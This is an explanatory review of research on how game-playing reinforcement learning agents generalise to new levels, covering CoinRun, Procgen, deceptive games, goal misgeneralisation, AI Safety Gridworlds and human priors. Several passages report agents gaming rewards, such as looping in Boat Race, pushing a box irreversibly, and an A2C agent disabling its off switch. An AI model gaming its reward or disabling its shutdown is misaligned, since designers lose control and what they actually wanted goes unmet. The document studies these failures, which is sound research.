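In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) suspected that the hidden levels had been too different from the training levels. So in 2020 a designer made the hidden levels by editing the public training levels. One had a single changed tile, another had several, and the third joined the top half of one training level to the bottom half of the other. Even so, only one of the five entries beat the random agent. That entry, Xybb, used Hu and colleagues' method and won 10 of 180 plays.

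Their agent Arcane applies this method to a DQN. It receives a large view centred on the avatar and a small view of the 5-by-5 area around it, because a new level may look unfamiliar as a whole but still contain small areas that look familiar. Arcane also converts the image into a grid of tile types, so it doesn't have to learn what each object looks like. The table shows its average scores after 200,000 training steps per game.

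| Training level | Score | Change for the hidden level | Score on hidden level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldDigger 0 | 133.0 | Several tiles | 126.6 |
| GoldDigger 1 | 67.7 | One tile | 69.4 |
| TreasureKeeper 0 | 20.3 | Several tiles | 17.0 |
| TreasureKeeper 1 | 5.0 | One tile | 7.3 |
| WaterPuzzle 0 | 15.0 | Several tiles | 0 |
| WaterPuzzle 1 | 0 | One tile | 0 |

In GoldDigger, where the player collects jewels and fights monsters, Arcane lost little or nothing on the edited levels. Even without the small view, the agent's score didn't drop between GoldDigger 1 (27.2) and the edited copy (29.4). Adding the small view raised both scores by about 40 points, so it helped the agent learn the game rather than preventing a drop on the edited level.

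WaterPuzzle is a maze with a key and a door, like the earlier VGDL example. Arcane won all 20 plays on one training level and none on the edited version, where it never reached the key. The game involves no chance, so one memorised route was enough to win every play on the training level. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2021, when nobody entered the contest and they ran a newer version of Arcane by itself. It won every play on the first level of TrappedHero and scored nothing on the other four.

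### Levels that get harder as the agent improves

A program can generate more levels if two are too few. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four GVGAI games and gave A2C agents a new level in every episode. Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 that controls features such as the number of enemies and the complexity of the layout.

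Some agents trained at maximum difficulty throughout. Others started at difficulty 0, which rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. Because these steps are equal, the difficulty rises on average while the agent wins more than half the time, and settles where it wins about half.

Training on gradually harder levels helped in Frogs. Agents that trained only on the hardest levels never won on them, while agents that started on easier levels won 57 percent of the time. But in Boulderdash, falling rocks and enemies kept killing the agent, and the difficulty never rose above about 0.2. On the hardest levels it scored 4.9, compared with 8.3 for an agent that had trained on them from the start. Rising difficulty also led to lower scores in Solarfox.

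In Zelda, Justesen and colleagues compared generated levels with the five that people had designed. The table shows average scores after 60 million steps.

| Training levels | Hardest generated levels | Fifth hand-made level |
|---|---|---|
| First hand-made level | 0.51 | −0.58 |
| First four hand-made levels | 2.37 | 1.91 |
| Generated, maximum difficulty | 3.56 | −0.62 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 0.96 |
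| None (random actions) | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Agents trained on four hand-made levels did better on a fifth hand-made level than agents trained on an endless supply of generated ones. The agents trained on generated levels had learned to play the kind of level that the generator produces. In Frogs, the agent that won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels won none of the five hand-made ones. One of those five has a river along the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

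### How many levels are enough?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how an agent's results change with the number of training levels. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. Because the coin is always at the far right, an agent could score well by always running right. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the researchers could create as many levels as they wanted.

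They trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. Agents with the unlimited supply each played about 2 million levels. At a similar pace, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer network and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
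|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between an agent's results on training levels and on new ones. With 100 training levels, the gap was about 33 percentage points for both the small network and the deeper one. With 2,000, it was 7 points for the deeper network and 17 for the small one.

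The gap can also shrink because an agent does worse on its training levels. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 8,000, the small network's gap fell from 33 points to 5, and more than a third of that drop came from worse training results.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only a small area at a time, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and closed only at around 128,000. In the smaller Doom mazes described earlier, agents gained nothing from more than 256 levels.

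CoinRun also allowed a better test of whether randomness helps, because the game stayed the same. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same 500 levels and replaced some of their chosen actions with random ones. This improved the agents' performance on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that the researchers tried. The result supports what Balla and colleagues later inferred from Aliens and Missile Command.

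### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. All the games use the same small image size and 15 actions, so one program can train on any of them. The GVGAI experiments of Justesen and colleagues inspired two of the games, Miner and Leaper. Agents overfitted to small sets of training levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels.

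In many of the games, agents trained on more levels also did better on those levels, once the training set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues think agents learn skills on the easier levels in a large set that help them with the harder ones.

They also gave the agent levels in a fixed order, to imitate how agents train on Atari games. The agent always started at the first level and advanced each time it completed one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, and its score rose as if it were learning to play. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that it had learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

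Training on 10,000 levels for every experiment would take a lot of computation, so the researchers recommended 500 levels for the normal games and 200 for an easier setting. Most agents tested this way will therefore do better on the levels they trained on than on new ones. The test compares how much different methods can learn from a limited number of levels.

### What recent work has found

Researchers still use the 200-level test in 2026. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 levels and tests them on an unlimited number of later ones. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement on unseen Procgen levels from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between the things it observes. The 2025 study of simplified Atari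 games found that agents also remain fragile when the game itself changes.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with random play on the same levels of eight Procgen games. After 8 million steps, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was almost the same in Miner (1.55 points) and Heist, a maze game with locks and keys (1.54 points). On new levels, however, the Miner agents scored 5.93, compared with 1.17 for random play, while the Heist agents scored 2.88, compared with 3.15 for random play. Despite the similar gaps, the Miner agents had learned a good deal that they could use on new levels, and the Heist agents had apparently learned nothing that they could use there.

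Keshari then trained Heist agents for 25 million steps. Their score on the training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, but on new levels they scored 3.00, still no better than chance. These agents also learned from 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so the change may not be due to longer training alone. Keshari notes that the agents Procgen's designers trained on the same easy setting also finished close to random play on new Heist levels, so the failure does not seem unique to Keshari's agents.

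The results also depended on how the agents picked actions during the test. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. The same Miner agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions but 0.60, worse than random play, when they always took the most likely one. Keshari suggests that an agent that only slightly favors some actions may repeat the same mistake indefinitely if it always takes its top choice.

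Arcane had shown the same effect in GoldDigger. When it always took the action it rated highest, its score fell from 133 on the training level to 36 on the edited copy. With some randomness, it fell only to 127. Hu and colleagues found that without randomness, the agent could get stuck walking into a wall. But in Fruitbot, another Procgen game, Keshari's agents did better when they took the most likely action.

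Keshari also examined the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven drew actions at random for the kind of agent in question. In nine of these, the test code had no explicit setting to do so.

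## How can a game reveal what an agent has learned?

In CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, an agent that looks for coins and one that just runs right would get the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to build a level in which they would behave differently.

### Two explanations and one change

Suppose that in every training level of the key-and-door game, the key lies right beside the door:

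```
wwwwwww
w..Akdw
wwwwwww
```

A trained agent wins by moving right twice. It may have learned that it needs a key, or it may just head for the door and pick up the key on the way. It may also have learned only to move right. Two changes to the level distinguish these possibilities.

| What the agent has learned | Training level | Key moved to the left end | Level mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, then go to the door | Wins in 2 ticks | Wins in 6 ticks | Wins in 2 ticks |
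| Go to the door | Wins in 2 ticks | Gets stuck at the door | Wins in 2 ticks |
| Move right | Wins in 2 ticks | Gets stuck at the door | Gets stuck at the wall |

The mirrored level is also a useful control. An agent might lose after the key has moved because the screen looks unfamiliar. If it wins the mirrored level, which looks at least as unfamiliar, that explanation becomes less likely.

The agent's path matters too, because agents with the same score can behave differently. An agent that walks straight to the door and keeps pushing against it has probably learned to go there, while one that wanders about may have learned nothing it can use in the new level.

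### Traps for planning agents

In *Deceptive Games* (2018), Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues built VGDL games to expose the weaknesses of GVGAI's planning agents. These agents have only 40 milliseconds per move, so they have to take shortcuts, and in each game a particular shortcut leads to a worse result.

A *greed trap* offers a small early reward that puts a larger one out of reach. In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths, and a wall closes behind it. The path with the nearer coins has fewer of them. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1. But an agent that rescues all three hostages can then defeat the enemies for 14 points each, while an agent that kills them loses the game. Flower and Invest reward patience. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing until it grows, and in Invest, bankers take points and return more later.

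In a *smoothness trap*, the best route lies among many fatal ones, so an agent that samples only a few possible futures tends to give up on it. For example, DeceptiZelda has a safe exit nearby and a more valuable one beyond a corridor of monsters. A *generality trap* breaks a rule that has held so far. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point and the tenth kills the player.

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents ten times on each of 11 levels and counted the runs that met their standard for good play. The table gives some of the results.

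| Agent | DeceptiCoins 1 | SisterSaviour | Flower | Invest | Mints, no exit | Mints, with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Return42 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| YBCriber | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| YOLOBOT | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| bladerunner | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy Search | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 36 agents (360 plays) | 116 | 14 | 133 | 124 | 235 | 48 |

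Every agent fell for at least one deception, and contest winners fell for different ones. The two DeceptiZelda levels were among the hardest, with 4 and 13 successes in 360 plays.

Explaining why a given agent failed is harder. Greedy Search should fall for a greed trap, yet it passed the first level of DeceptiCoins every time, while OLETS never did. Anderson and colleagues suggest that bladerunner failed in WaferThinMints because it forms general rules about objects, but they inferred this from its results. Some results also changed between rounds of tests. In Invest, bladerunner succeeded in all ten plays in the first round and in none in the second.

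A low score can result from a sensible choice. When the researchers added an exit to WaferThinMints, most agents left before collecting nine mints. The GVGAI contests ranked agents by wins before points, so leaving early made sense for agents built to enter them. SisterSaviour is a better test of greed because the tempting choice loses the game.

### The agent that waited in the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested learning agents on four of these games. They trained five A2C agents on each game for 5 million frames and compared them with six planners.

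In Invest, the learning agents averaged 69.6 points, outscoring five of the six planners. In videos of their play, an agent would collect the coins, pay the green banker, walk to a far corner and wait. When the banker came back with the money after 30 ticks, the agent returned, paid him again and went back to its corner. It could have reinvested sooner by waiting next to him.

The walk took about as long as the payout took to arrive. Bontrager and colleagues think the agent happened to be in the corner when the money arrived and learned to connect the two. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did. All five agents behaved this way, some using the top corner and others the bottom one. The agents may have treated the corner as a cause of the reward or used the walk to time it. The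 researchers did not change the room or the delay to find out which.

In Flower, the agents got worse as they learned. At first they reached the flowers slowly, so the flowers had time to grow. Then they found an efficient route and picked the flowers too early. A high score in this game is therefore poor evidence of patience, and Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners scored well only because they were bad at collecting flowers.

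The learning agents also had the lowest average in WaferThinMints, at −6.21. The researchers take this as a sign that broken rules are especially hard for learning agents. But the agents were still improving when training ended, so they may just have needed more training.

### The agent that ignored the coin

In those games, the rewards led agents to play poorly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a correct reward but changed the levels after training. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

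The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was trained for. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead.

Counting coins is not enough to detect goal misgeneralisation, because an agent running right will hit many of them by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a weak preference for coins.

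The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and those estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The agent had therefore learned one substitute for the coin, moving right, for choosing actions and another, the wall, for estimating reward.

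Another of their experiments resembles the key-and-door example. Agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

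Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares how well two models predict an agent's path. In one model, the agent is heading for some square, and in the other, it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal for paths to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

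### How much variety prevents the mistake?

In CoinRun, agents did much better at finding the coin in the test when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and agents learned to find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

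*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few revealing levels may not be enough. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could play perfectly for the substitute goal and still fall short on the real one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that plays perfectly for the substitute goal loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may produce this agent.

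The team then varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed about 10 percent of the levels to be distinguishing to learn the right goal in the keys-and-chests game and in the game where the cheese was usually in a corner. They needed about 1 percent in the game where the cheese was usually on a dish.

Training can use rare levels more efficiently by concentrating on levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. In the corner maze, this worked when the rare levels made up 1 percent of training levels. But in the keys-and-chests game, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's past results, which gave poor estimates on levels where the agent had never done well. The approach also needs a source of distinguishing levels and a reward that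 is correct in them.

### Colour or shape?

A test can reveal what an agent has learned even when neither choice is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this much more widely. They trained agents to reach one object, or two in order, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so the yellow gem result does not hold in general, even for agents in mazes.

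They also gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

An object that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, and they often still favored features of the first object after training on the second. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network and one learning method.

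### Scores the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) examines rewards that leave out something the designer cares about. In its small grid games, the agent receives an ordinary reward, while a *performance function* hidden from the agent measures what the designers want.

In one game, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, the quick route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a short detour earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore push the box into the corner.

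In Boat Race, the agent is meant to sail laps around a track. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for every move. It can also gain a point every two moves by going back and forth across one arrow. This earns 50 points in a 100-move episode, the same as sailing laps, without making any progress around the track.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, for a million steps. Both learned to get high rewards but did badly on the hidden measure in four of the games, including these two. In a fifth game, A2C learned to press a button that disabled its off switch, but Rainbow did not.

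The researchers acknowledge that this can seem unfair, since an agent cannot directly know what the hidden score measures. They expected both agents to fail because neither method has a way to infer what a designer intended. The results are evidence that the rewards were incomplete and that these methods follow them anyway, but not that an agent understood the real aim and disregarded it.

In other games the two scores are identical. In one, agents learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the researchers then moved the bridge by one cell. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. The agents ran into the lava or kept bumping into a wall, which is a failure of capability.

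*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the games to text and tested four language models without telling them the aim. In the game with the off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.3. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. It walked into the tile on purpose and concluded that it had picked the item up.

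The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B sailed proper laps in Boat Race and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure, while GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth and scored 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1. Giving it as much room to reason as the Thinking version did not help, but telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22.0. That instruction closed more than half the gap between the two Qwen models, so not being told the aim evidently mattered a good deal, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem.

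### One test for each capability

In a complicated game, any of several weaknesses can produce the same low score. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of very simple tests that each focus on a key capability. Many tests come in a range of sizes, so researchers can see where an agent starts to fail.

In the memory test, the agent sees one of two signals at the start and has to repeat it *N* steps later. DQN, which had no memory, could not do this for any delay longer than one step. An A2C agent with a recurrent network did well with delays of up to 30 steps but was no better than chance beyond that, because its training method only looked back 30 steps.

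The exploration test, Deep Sea, uses an *N* × *N* grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/*N* points, and the agent earns 1 point only if it moves right every time. The best possible total is therefore 0.99, but the small penalties encourage the agent to move left. The action that moves the agent right also varies from cell to cell.

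An agent acting at random succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, or once in 1,024 episodes when *N* is 10 and about once in 10<sup>15</sup> when *N* is 50. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only Bootstrapped DQN, a version of DQN designed for exploration, performed well on large grids.

The researchers suggest using these tests to find out why an agent fails at a larger task. For example, if it cannot connect an action to a reward 20 steps later, better exploration may not help. But a test result only gives a possible cause. An agent can be bad at exploring and still fail in a particular game for another reason, and one that remembers a single signal for 30 steps may not be able to remember a route.

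### What else could explain a failure?

Before concluding that an agent has learned the wrong goal, researchers need to rule out simpler causes.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent does not recognise an object | Change only how the object looks, or read the agent's reasoning if it writes any |
| It never found the better option in training | Start some training episodes close to that option |
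| It had too little training | Continue until its score stops rising |
| The test levels are too hard | Train another agent directly on levels of that kind |
| It sometimes succeeds by luck | Compare it with an agent that ignores the object |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the fourth control. Some of their test levels were impossible, so they judged other agents against the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

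The CoinRun experiment does not rule out the first cause. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Agents with the same type of network learned to find moved coins when 2 percent of the training levels had them, so the network was capable of it, but the original agent may never have learned to recognise a coin away from the wall. The test shows that this agent did not seek the moved coin, but not whether it would have sought a coin it recognised.

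Poor exploration can be just as hard to rule out as a cause of failure. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on Boat Race, the models immediately found the back-and-forth trick and never tried a full lap, so they had no chance to learn that laps were an alternative. In another game, where the agent has to cross an island without touching the water, most of the models mistook water for the goal. Entering the water ended the game early, which lost them fewer points than wandering about, so training reinforced the mistake.

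Even a well-controlled result may depend on details of the game. The preference for colour over shape did not hold up across other objects, and the share of revealing levels that agents needed ranged from about 1 to 10 percent in similar mazes. A single clear failure can disprove a general claim, such as the idea that a correct reward guarantees the right goal. Passing a test supports much less because, as Leike and colleagues point out, a set of tests cannot prove that there is no problem.

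Researchers can check whether a result depends on the grid by recreating the same choice in another setting. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* turns five of the gridworlds into text scenarios about office and programming work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. If an agent makes the same mistake in both versions, the grid is unlikely to be the cause.

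## How do people learn a new game, compared with machines?

People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game. A person who starts CoinRun will probably guess that the coin is worth having, while a learning agent that starts from a random network has no reason to prefer the coin to the wall behind it. Researchers can design custom games where some of people's knowledge doesn't help, to see how much it matters.

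### What people already know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink slime, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made altered versions, most of which changed only how the game looked, so the shortest route stayed the same. They recruited 120 new players for each version and told them to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but gave them no hint about the goal.

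| Version | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, plus decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
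| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| All of this visual knowledge masked at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The pictures helped players choose their route. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the pictures.

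Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important knowledge is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. The times support this ranking less clearly than they seem to, because two versions of the game also included changes from other versions. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to a version that already had plain blocks, and making every platform different added 2.9 minutes to one that already had a confusing background. On their own, plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and the confusing background added 2.9.

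The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard the last version was. So many players quit before finishing that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

People might also have slowed down simply because the altered screens were harder to read. To check, the researchers trained the curiosity-driven agent described earlier on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of platforms made no significant difference to the agent. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. Its network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so it also relies on visual similarity. The results are averages over only the runs in which the agent succeeded.

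In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed about 4 million. When the textures were unfamiliar, people needed 6,500 actions, while the agent's total hardly changed. This reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining advantage must have come from knowledge of things other than the textures, or from better learning.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

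### An agent that builds a theory of the game

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent (EMPA), which has some of this knowledge from the start. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only when they touch. It has to find out which particular rules apply.

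EMPA's theory of a game is a VGDL description, with kinds of object, effects of collisions and conditions for winning and losing. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible descriptions. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

*p*(*θ* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *θ*, *a*) × *p*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is a theory, *s* is the series of game states so far and *a* is the series of actions. The left side is the theory's probability given those states and actions. EMPA starts with all theories equally likely, so the most probable theory is the one that best predicts the states so far. A theory becomes less probable if a collision has an effect it doesn't explain, or if an effect it predicts doesn't occur.

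Suppose EMPA plays a version of the key-and-door game that has no time limit and in which the avatar carries the key.

1. EMPA has never seen the avatar touch the door or the key, so it makes both contacts its goals. It tries the door first, which pushes the avatar back.
2. EMPA assumes that a collision always has the same effect, so one bump is enough for it to adopt the rule that doors block the avatar.
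3. It touches the key, which disappears. The avatar is now carrying something new, so earlier contacts may turn out differently, and EMPA makes touching the door a goal again.
4. This time the door disappears and the game is won. EMPA restricts its old rule to avatars without a key. It also infers that the player wins when no doors are left. The winning condition can't be that no keys are left, because that was already true several moves earlier.
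5. On the next level, EMPA simulates moves using its theory and heads for the key, then the door.

GVGAI's planning agents received an accurate forward model, whereas EMPA has to build its own. EMPA's planner rewards partial progress. If the theory is that the player wins by collecting every diamond, a simulated state scores higher when fewer diamonds remain or the avatar is closer to one. Like Iterated Width, the planner drops states that contain nothing new. EMPA makes a new plan when the avatar, or a dangerous object near it, is not where the theory predicted.

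### Ninety games

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games, made up of 17 GVGAI games, 10 of their own and variants of both. They also had 300 people play six games each, so each game had 20 players. All the objects appeared as plain coloured squares, as in Dubey's second version, and the colours differed from person to person.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

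In Zelda, people and EMPA could win all five levels within 500 steps, for an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. DDQN, a variant of DQN, took 100,000 steps to win four levels. Counting only those steps, its efficiency was 0.8 × 4/100,000 = 0.000032, about 300 times lower. It did not win the fifth level within a million steps.

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two thirds of the 90 games and less efficient on about a third. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better than DDQN on average.

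People usually finished within 1,000 actions, a point at which both deep learning agents were still acting mostly at random. The researchers therefore use these agents to show how much an agent could gain from humanlike knowledge, not as serious rivals to EMPA or as models of human learning.

The main objection is that EMPA was given the vocabulary the games are written in. It considers 14 types of collision effect, all taken from VGDL, and receives a list of objects instead of an image. It is also given the identity of the avatar and the walls from the start. A game designed around a different kind of rule could leave EMPA with no correct theory to find.

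Tsividis and colleagues answer that they set out to model people, who also start with prior knowledge. They add that, given more computation, EMPA could learn to identify the avatar and the walls. They leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match its vocabulary less closely, and whether machines could acquire such knowledge from experience.

This answer justifies EMPA as a model of human learning, but it doesn't show that EMPA would learn equally fast in games outside VGDL. EMPA's success also depended on how it explored and planned, not just on the vocabulary. When the researchers replaced its goal-directed exploration with random actions and kept everything else, it failed at many games, about as often as DDQN did. Removing parts of the planner also led to more failures.

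### Looking for theories in the brain

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, looked for signs of this kind of learning in brain scans of people playing VGDL games. They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represents the player's theory of the game. Activity linked to changes in the theory appeared there and in two visual regions further back, the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus. When the theory changed, its representation briefly strengthened, and information seemed to flow from the front of the brain to the back.

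These results fit the idea that people revise a theory as they play, but they don't show that the theory consists of rules like EMPA's. *From Interaction to Abstraction* (2026) used brain scans of people playing games to compare several kinds of AI system, including a large language model trained to reason. It reports behavioural and brain evidence that such reasoning models learn games in a humanlike way. If a system without an explicit list of rules can also predict brain activity, the scans can't single out EMPA's account.

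### Testing what an agent has learned about a world

An agent can win a game without understanding most of it, so its win rate is only an indirect measure of how well it understands the game. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing an agent's *world model*, its internal picture of how its environment works, with games whose rules or goals are hidden or change during play. The games should have a new structure, be learnable by ordinary people, and vary in what the player has to understand, from physics to the intentions of other players.

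They recommend limiting the number of attempts and recording how agents explore as well as whether the agents win. They acknowledge that researchers still lack good ways to measure the quality of a world model, and that an agent might adapt quickly without one.

AutumnBench, from Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separates learning from testing. It has 43 small grid worlds. In one of them, for example, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. The player first explores without any goal or reward and may restart at will. A test follows, of one of three types:

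- **Prediction:** the player watches a sequence with parts of the grid covered and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** one rule changes during play, and the player has to identify when.
- **Planning:** the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The human baseline was 90.2 percent across all 129 tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, scored 39.9 percent. Opus 4.6 did worst at detecting changes (19.8 percent) and best at planning (55.8 percent). But an agent that acted at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 39.9 percent of the time, so the planning score is weak evidence of understanding. Stronger models have come out since, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap between humans and models may now be much smaller.

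People also explored differently, restarting and waiting more often than the first five models. Restarts and waits each made up about an eighth of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7 percent of any of those models' actions. These figures count repeated clicks on the same cell, or repeated presses of the same arrow key, only once. Some of the people's waits may not have been deliberate, because the game recorded a wait whenever they did nothing. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to check whether one change makes a difference. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people were running experiments, but note that they have not shown that restarting caused the better scores.

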